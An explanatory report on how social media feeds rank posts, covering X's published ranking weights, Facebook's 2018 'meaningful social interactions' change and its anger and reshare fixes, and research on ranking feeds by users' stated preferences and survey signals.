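# Redesigning social media ranking to reward cooperation and resist manipulation: the proposals and what stands in their way

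## How a feed decides what to show, and what reformers want to change

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter) puts together for each user when they open the app. There are more posts than anyone has time to read, so their order largely decides what people see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The simplest order is the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the clicks, comments, shares and viewing time that the platform expects each one to produce.

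Researchers, activists and some platforms have proposed ranking posts by other criteria. Some would reward posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Others would ask users what they value and rank by the answers, favour constructive posts, or give less weight to the most extreme accounts. All of these proposals would change the ranking system, which is fairly simple in outline.

### From candidate posts to a final order

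X is the easiest platform to describe, because it is the only major network that publishes parts of its ranking code, as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes. (The researchers in that article thought the release too thin to be much use. X published more in August 2026, including the numbers below.)

X's system first gathers candidate posts. According to the notes to its May code release (X, 2026), these are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that a machine-learning model picks as a likely match for the user's history. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. The system scores these and keeps 50, of which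 35 reach the user. It keeps 15 extra because a final check for spam, violence and similar content will remove some.

For every candidate, the model then estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost it, share it, watch the video or follow the author, and how likely they are to mute, block or report. JOPR counts about sixty such estimates per post. The model bases them mostly on what similar users did with similar posts. The estimate for any one post is poor. The Knight essay puts the share of recommended posts that people engage with at under 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. Across millions of users, though, the estimates are accurate enough to identify which posts will spread.

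The third step turns the predictions into one score per post. The formula that does this is the value model, and on X it is a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

Each probability is a signal, a number about a single post that enters the value model. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company's staff choose the weights, which set how much a reply counts relative to a like. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists X's main weights as of August: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply or a quote, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

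In a hypothetical example, a feed ranks two posts using only predicted likes and replies. Post A is a neighbour's photo of a community garden, and Post B is a jibe at a politician. The model predicts that Post A will get more likes and Post B will start more arguments in the replies.

| | Post A (garden) | Post B (jibe) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of a reply | 1% | 3% |
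| Score with like = 0.5, reply = 5 | 0.05 + 0.05 = **0.10** | 0.01 + 0.15 = **0.16** |
| Score with like = 0.5, reply = 1 | 0.05 + 0.01 = **0.06** | 0.01 + 0.03 = **0.04** |

With X's August weights the jibe comes first. Cut the reply weight from 5 to 1 and the garden comes first, although the posts, the user and the predictions are all the same as before. (The two posts tie at a reply weight of 2.)

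Weights can also be negative. X gives a report a weight of −234, so if the model predicted even a 1 in 2,000 chance that this user would report the jibe, its score under the August weights would fall from 0.16 to about 0.04, well below the garden's. A popular claim divides 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like, and concludes that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply a prediction about one viewer, and the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received.

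After adding up the scores, the system reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score and a third to 43.75%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. It also cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a quarter. Then it sorts the remaining posts, inserts the advertisements and sends the feed.

The weights change, so any table of them describes only one point in time. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708, while the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

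### Why platforms rank by engagement

A platform's managers care about income and about whether people will still be using the app next year. Neither goal helps to decide which post to show a user at a given moment, since nobody has a good way to trace a single placement to its long-term effect. Platforms use engagement instead. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it gives them immediate feedback on every post in the feed, such as whether the user replied or scrolled past. By the essay's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years produces feedback on more than half a million videos.

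Engagement is also closely tied to revenue, because people who keep scrolling see more ads. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), $63.06 billion of that came from advertising, and Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier at a 14% higher average price. Engagement is still only a stand-in for what the company wants, and the engineers know it, which is why they add so many corrections to the core formula.

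Before a platform changes a weight for everyone, its engineers normally test the change on a random share of users, say one in a hundred. Because users are assigned at random, the new weight is the likely cause if the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain. The engineers compare the groups on a metric, which is a number about the whole system, such as average minutes per day or the share of users who return within a week. Staff use metrics to judge whether a ranking change worked, unlike signals, which are used to rank posts. JOPR found that X's code has a related built-in tool that can sort every pairing of a post and a viewer into one of 100 fixed groups and hold back a chosen percentage for comparison, though the published setting is zero.

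Such tests are good at detecting quick changes in what users do, but worse at detecting changes in what people write, because hardly any author will adopt a new style for 1% of the audience. They also detect only what the metric covers, so a company that measures minutes per day will not learn from the test whether its users have come to despise their neighbours.

### What reformers want instead

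In this debate, rewarding cooperation means ranking posts higher when they help opposed groups understand or trust each other, even if the groups still disagree. Two people can keep arguing about taxes while each thinks the other is a decent person with reasons for their view. The best-known proposal is bridging-based ranking, which favours content expected to have this effect, usually by looking for approval from people who normally disagree.

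The case against ranking by engagement is that it favors the wrong posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which sensational, moralizing and toxic posts, and posts hostile to the other side, drew more engagement. A value model that gives weight to predicted replies will tend to rank such posts higher, as it did the jibe above, and the people who write them notice. The Knight essay describes US politicians who learned to be less civil because incivility got them attention. However, the essay cautions against putting all the blame on the algorithm and attributes such patterns to both the ranking and how people behave. That seems right, and it limits what a new formula can be expected to achieve.

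The other aim is to resist manipulation, so that organised or fake accounts cannot easily gain reach. On a system like X's, a thousand purchased likes do not add a thousand half-points to a post, because the formula uses predictions. But those predictions are based on records of behaviour, including the behaviour of fake accounts. JOPR makes a similar caveat about mass reporting, which the published formula does not count directly but which could still affect the model's training or the post's moderation.

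Small changes in ranking may also be enough to greatly affect how far a post spreads. The Knight essay describes a simulation of a post spreading through a network. Making users 10% less likely to see the post hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold. The essay notes that the exact numbers mean little, but if a modest demotion can greatly reduce a post's reach, a modest boost can presumably increase it.

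Publishing the weights lets outsiders check how a platform ranks posts, but it also shows manipulators how much each kind of engagement counts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* raised this risk about an earlier release of the code.

### The units of success

Most reformers who want less hostility measure it as affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side rather than disagreement about policy. For example, a voter is affectively polarized if they would be upset to see their daughter marry a supporter of the other party, even if they agree with that party on the minimum wage.

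Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group, from 0 (very cold) to 100 degrees (very warm). If a Democrat gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 25, the gap is 55 degrees, and a smaller gap means less affective polarization. For scale, Stray and colleagues report that the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

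Studies use different questions, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the thermometer gap in a survey has a standard deviation of 30 degrees, about two-thirds of people typically fall within 30 degrees of the average. A new ranking that narrows the average gap by 3 degrees then has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the middle of the group past 4% of the others. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a commonly used rule of thumb that an effect of 0.2 is small.

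The choice of unit can make the same result seem small or large. In the data of Stray and colleagues, a shift of 0.027 standard deviations on an index of affective polarization accompanied a change of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap. The shift seems negligible in standard deviations, but 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of rising polarization, at 0.6 degrees a year. Both figures are accurate, so readers should check which one a headline uses.

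Any such number is also subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for raising it. The textbook case is YouTube, which until 2012 ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, reasonably assuming that people click on what they want to watch. Uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails, clicks became a worse guide to what viewers wanted, and YouTube switched to expected viewing time.

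X seems to be going through the same thing with replies. According to Mick, it now labels posts that fish for replies, and X says that predicted replies to such a post don't count in its ranking. Mick could not confirm that this exclusion is active. The signals reformers propose can be manipulated too. If approval from both political camps earned reach, some people would write posts that deserved it, but others would set up accounts in both camps to fake that approval.

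### Where proposals get stuck

The obstacles are of three kinds: technical, measurement and commercial.

A new signal has to work for every user, on posts that are minutes old, in the moment it takes a feed to load. The Knight essay calls speed an overriding consideration and says that platforms do not treat a slower app as an option. Likes are easier to predict than approval across a political divide because they are plentiful. Predicting that approval requires knowing roughly where the divide lies and having enough reactions from each side, and the signal has to stay reliable when people fake those reactions.

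The effect of ranking on trust is hard to measure because click logs don't show trust clearly. Researchers have to survey people, and only some respond. Attitudes may also take months to change, and by then much of the sample has usually dropped out. A null result can therefore mean that the ranking had no effect, or that the study was too small or too short to detect one.

The plainest obstacle is commercial. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson compares feeds to cars because business models drive the design of both, and the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable. Based on Meta's accounts, if a kinder ranking led people to see 1% fewer ads at unchanged prices, it would cost the company about $630 million a quarter.

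## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed, the main feed in its app. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told product teams to focus less on finding relevant content for people and more on getting them to interact with friends and family. The company called the new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know more about this change than about any other attempt by a large platform to alter its ranking for a stated social purpose, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to the US authorities in 2021. Journalists then obtained redacted copies.

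### Two reasons for the change

Facebook said it made the change for its users' well-being. Zuckerberg pointed to research suggesting that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for people than interacting with each other. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and presented this as a worthwhile sacrifice.

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the switch. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that likes, comments and reshares fell throughout 2017, and that people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist said in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

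In 2018, Facebook had two motives for showing less video and more conversation. The change would bring back comments and, if the research was right, be good for users. An employee connected the two in an internal training video, saying that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. It became clear which motive mattered more only later, when staff proposed fixes that would have reduced interactions.

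### How the points worked

Facebook staff had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights were based partly on what users called meaningful and partly on what kept them posting.

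For the first half of 2018 the main values were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A photo or video also qualified a message or reshare. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Accounts of the documents differ on some items. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP to an event, Hagey and Horwitz 30.)

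This scale does not distinguish a kind comment from an insult. A comment saying "this is a disgrace, take it down" would have given the post 30 points, before any multiplier. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, a Facebook researcher raised this problem in December 2019, pointing out that users who commented to complain did not know that the algorithm treated the complaint as meaningful engagement and would show them more of the same.

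Staff added up the points across the platform to measure whether a change had worked. The same points were the weights in the value model that ranked each user's feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's reconstruction, the model was a weighted sum like X's, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. Using the same points for both purposes made it hard for staff to detect a mistake in the weights from the total, because a post that started a fight raised its own score as well as the total.

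The following illustration counts interactions after they have happened and ignores the relationship multipliers. Post A is a photo of someone's new puppy, and Post B is an attack on a politician.

| | Post A (puppy) | Post B (attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 × 1 = 200 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Reactions | 10 × 5 = 50 | 40 angry × 5 = 200 |
| Long comments | 2 × 30 = 60 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| **Total** | **310** | **1,140** |
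| **Total if anger counts for nothing** | **310** | **940** |

The puppy post (Post A) drew almost twice as many responses, but the attack (Post B) gets over three times the points. Comments account for almost all of the gap. Even with anger weighted at zero, the weight of a comment would have to fall from 30 to below 7.5 for the puppy post to come first. But the multipliers could make a large difference. If all of the attack's interactions were between strangers and all of the puppy post's were between friends at full value, the attack would score 342, or 282 with anger at zero.

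### What happened after the launch

The change mostly worked for the business. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. An internal note from November 2019, which Metz describes, also credits MSI with increasing revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. But in April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer did much to increase how often people opened the app.

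Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, as Facebook had wanted. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Publishers noticed that the new formula rewarded posts that provoked arguments. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while the company's articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, since its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018. But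 a Facebook researcher looked into it in November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties complained too. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with parties in Europe. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

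The Polish figure has become the best-known number, but it is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has turned negative has an interest in blaming the algorithm. Outside data only partly supports the complaint. In a report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender found that negative posts by Polish parties became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere. His data is therefore better evidence that the reward for negativity grew than that the parties responded to it.

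### Did the ranking change make politics worse?

Facebook responded that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. This is true, but the company's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the new formula gave parties and publishers a reason to be more divisive, which it could do even in a country that was already divided.

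In 2026 the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio tried to measure the effect with surveys in *Ranking for engagement*. They compared changes in two groups over time, assuming that both would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking. In Italy the groups were people who did and did not use the internet as a main source for forming political opinions. After January 2018 the internet group became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to the other group, to place themselves outside the moderate centre (the average before the change was 36%). The difference was statistically clear from the third month. Affective polarization also rose in the internet group relative to the other, by about 0.12 standard deviations based on the figures in the article's table, although its text gives 0.9.

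In the United States, the economists compared Facebook users with people who used other social media. Relative to that group, Facebook users became about 7 percentage points more likely to describe themselves as very liberal or very conservative, from an average of 19%.

These results fit the complaints, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so internet use serves as a proxy for Facebook use. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, which may have affected people who follow politics online differently from people who watch it on television. Excluding the months before the election makes the estimates larger, which eases this concern, but the data still include the period of coalition talks that followed. The American comparison rests on six surveys over three and a half years.

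Germano and colleagues also built a model of how such a change could do harm. In the model, a click raises a news item's popularity by 1, and a click followed by a like or share raises it by 1 + η. The platform chooses η, the extra weight on likes and shares, and ranks items by popularity. People tend to click on items near the top and on items they agree with. They like or share only items close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so more often. If the platform raises η, items at the extremes move up, get more clicks, and move up further.

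The result reverses if moderates are as keen to share as everyone else. Most people are near the middle, so a higher η promotes moderate and more accurate items. The economists think this may describe non-political material such as film recommendations. If so, the same weights could have improved the selection of posts about puppies while making the political posts worse, which would help explain why Facebook's staff found both good and bad effects.

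Most research on feeds is about whether they change the people who read them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this leaves out their effect on what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones, and over time the supply of posts changes for everyone. A user's feed can therefore become nastier even if the user hasn't changed, because other people now write nastier posts.

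Facebook tested the scale three times before the launch, but only on a subset of users, so it could hardly have detected a shift in what people posted. Germano and colleagues make a similar point about later experiments in which changing some users' feeds for three months had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Clementson's argument seems right, but the evidence that such a shift happened in 2018 is mostly testimony from the people who were posting.

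### Taking the weight off reshares

A formula meant for friends and family helped political pages so much mainly because of a component that staff called "downstream MSI". When a newspaper or politician posted something, the formula gave little credit for the chance that a user would like it. Most of the credit came from the number of comments, reactions and further reshares the post was predicted to get from the user's friends if the user reshared it. Posts that people would pass on and argue about therefore did well.

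Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Others later tested reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts and found that this helped reduce false content. They got the change approved for both categories in spring 2020.

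The fix worked only on posts that Facebook's software recognised as civic or health-related, and the software missed a lot of them in many of the countries where the company feared violence. Facebook's internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, therefore proposed a one-month test of removing downstream MSI from all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The test would also slow fast-moving reshares in a second group and demote posts two or more reshares from the original in a third. Staff considered these measures easier to defend because none required anyone to judge what a post said.

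Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg about extending the change. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then MSI was both a means of making Facebook better for its users and a metric that reforms could not materially reduce, even if they were meant to repair the damage it had done.

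Facebook lowered the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020. According to the Knight essay, comments kept a high weight, so posts written to start arguments probably did even better, though the essay has no data from after the change. Comments were also easy to fake. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that until autumn 2020 a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and that people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Facebook then stopped counting one-character comments. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list an internal plan to exclude bullying and engagement bait from one version of the metric.

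### Setting anger to zero

Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, on the theory that choosing an emoji takes a little more effort and shows a stronger response. Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

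Facebook was still slow to remove the incentive. It cut the weight of all reactions from 5 to 4 in 2018, and managers rejected proposals in 2019 to treat anger differently from other reactions. Some of the hesitation was reasonable, as one employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. In 2020, further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 and then, in September, set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

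After the change, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. This is the clearest case in the documents of an improvement that did not hurt the company. Activity may have held steady because angry reactions were rare. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry clicks added only about 2 billion points, while likes added 63 billion.

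By the same arithmetic, the change probably left most of the incentive in place, since an infuriating post still collects comments, as Post B did above. In October 2021, a year after the change, Confederation, a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other party in Poland, had not noticed much impact.

### Demotions that did nothing

Facebook could also demote a post that its software judged to be harmful, for example by halving the post's score. An average post scored a few hundred points, so this was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion would still leave the post above everything else in the feed, and it would take more than twenty halvings to bring it down to an ordinary score. Demotions were therefore least effective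 on the posts that the formula spread most widely. One employee worried that "civic demotions" were "not working".

Some proposals would have reduced the influence of the users responsible for the extreme scores. A user who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on Facebook's ranking than one who interacted with 15, and these hyperactive users were on average much more partisan. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that the accounts were bots or were run by people working in shifts. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a proposal called "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Data scientists thought it would also help against coordinated manipulation like Russia's attempt in 2016.

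Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that the proposal would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. People who heard the discussions also recall him asking what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared a lot to sell cookies. Zuckerberg approved the proposal but cut its strength by 80%.

Demotions can be abused as well. Staff built a tool to find "hate bait", meaning posts that attract many hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves. Facebook used it in groups but not on pages. People familiar with the discussions said this was because the tool would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that and said the reason was that anyone could have suppressed a page by filling its comments with abuse.

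### The "bad for the world" test

The clearest conflict between improving the feed and increasing use of the app arose in a Facebook experiment. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, November 2020) reports that Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large reach were more likely to be rated bad. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts.

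The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team's summary described the results as good except for this decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable material in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

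Roose and colleagues give no figure for the drop in sessions, so it is hard to say how much use Facebook was unwilling to give up. An early test also could not show whether people who saw fewer such posts would have stayed on Facebook longer over the years. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, said Facebook never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

Facebook took a stronger step the same month, a few days after the US presidential election. With false claims of fraud spreading, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages on both sides became less visible. Employees asked at a staff meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent.

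## Ranking by what users say they want

Facebook used its "bad for the world" survey to demote some posts but still ranked the rest by predicted engagement. Some researchers want to go further and rank posts mainly by what people say they want to see, which they call stated preferences. Clicks, replies and viewing time are called revealed preferences because economists read them as showing what a person wants, whatever the person says.

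Economists have usually trusted revealed preferences more, since people can say they want something without acting on it and like to sound better than they are. The case for stated preferences is that users scroll quickly and largely out of habit. Someone who spends an hour arguing with a stranger may well wish they had never seen the post. How much the choice between the two matters depends on how much the posts users say they want differ from the ones they engage with.

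### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the first ten tweets of each participant's chronological feed.

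Participants then rated all of these tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about their own opponents. Finally, for each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it.

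| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

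By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the difference in anger was close to medium overall and close to large for political tweets. Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall. But they liked its political choices less than the political tweets in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

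The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Strangers' tweets may also account for some of the gap, because a chronological feed contains only followed accounts.

A newer audit avoids that problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm favoured when it chose among those posts. This negative correlation was mainly among Democrats. For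 Republicans the correlation was close to zero, and slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. The posts that people liked or reposted mostly fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well and, for Democrats, slightly contradicted those values. A value model that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, as X's did in August 2026, would be heavily influenced by people rebuking each other. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people.

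### Reordering the tweets by users' own answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see such tweets, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed, and more happiness.

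However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side. In the simulation, attacks on the reader's own side became rarer while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so a larger share of the remaining attacks targeted the other side. The new feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made people feel about either side.

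Ranking by stated preferences may not reduce affective polarization, because it can make a feed more pleasant for each user without giving them any reason to think better of their opponents.

The loss of opposing views may be avoidable. The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so few of them may have been civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. But that version no longer ranks purely by what users want, because the researchers decided that hostility was bad.

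*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) provides weak evidence that users may want some variety. The researchers asked 20 young adults to put together an ideal news feed for an invented person. Diversity was among the values that guided the participants' choices, and the resulting feeds had more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed. But people may be more even-handed when choosing for someone else than for themselves, and the study excluded volunteers whose stated and revealed preferences already matched.

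### How a platform turns a few answers into a signal

Companies can't ask every user about every post, so they survey a few users about a few posts, train a model to predict how other users would answer, and add the prediction to the value model.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank Reels, its short videos. In a random share of viewing sessions, Facebook asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to yes or no and train a small model on them. The model's inputs include the main system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. For any user and video, the model outputs the probability of a yes, which is added to the final ranking formula as another signal. Videos with a high probability get a modest boost,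 and those with a low one move down.

When Facebook's older rules for guessing interests flagged a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Another group at Meta published the formula for a similar system. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, predict the probability *p* that a user would say they are likely to come back for more posts like this one. The ranking score then changes as follows:

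- if *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α
- if *p* is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − *p*)
- otherwise, change nothing

The company chooses α and β. A video with *p* = 0.18 loses twice as much as one with *p* = 0.28. The wide middle band keeps uncertain predictions from affecting the ranking.

Survey answers are so scarce that they may have almost no effect on a model trained on all the data at once. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

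Their solution keeps the two kinds of data apart during training. The main part of the model learns from behaviour. A small add-on learns only from answers, by comparing pairs of videos and scoring the one that satisfied the user above the one that did not. The main part can read the add-on's output, but behavioural data cannot alter the add-on. Training then minimises a total:

total error = error on behaviour + λ₁ × error on answers + λ₂ × error of the main ranking on the answered pairs

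The last term shifts the main ranking towards what people said, and λ₂ sets how strongly. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and viewing time rose by about half a percent in both.

Sources differ on how widely platforms use surveys in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop of 18 people, most of them current or former employees of large platforms. (A journal version appeared in 2025 as *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*.) Five of the seven platforms represented already predicted survey answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the use of surveys in recommendations as "far from pervasive". Both could be right, since platforms that send staff to such a workshop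 are probably the ones most interested in surveys.

### What the answers are worth

Predicted answers are noisy. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation (0.2 squared). Milli's simulation used people's real answers, so a platform working from predictions should expect a weaker effect per post, though it would have thousands of posts to choose from instead of twenty. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that a model's accuracy may differ between subjects, such as cats and politics.

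The people who answer surveys are not typical either. Meta corrects for this by weighting answers, so if new users answer half as often as others, each of their answers counts double. Bakhshi and colleagues weight by age, region, time on the platform and past behaviour. Weighting works for traits that the company records, but it doesn't correct for people of the same age, region and habits who skip surveys because they are fed up with the app, and whose answers may matter most.

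Translation adds another difficulty. Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed users in 18 countries and checked the translated questions by having them translated back. But to test whether people understood the main question, they interviewed only eight participants, all in the United States. Back-translation can't show whether people in one country tick "very likely" more readily than people elsewhere. If they do, then under a single cut-off the same enthusiasm could earn a boost in one country but not another. The problem may be manageable, since a Facebook model of comment quality from 2019 reportedly worked well in languages other than English.

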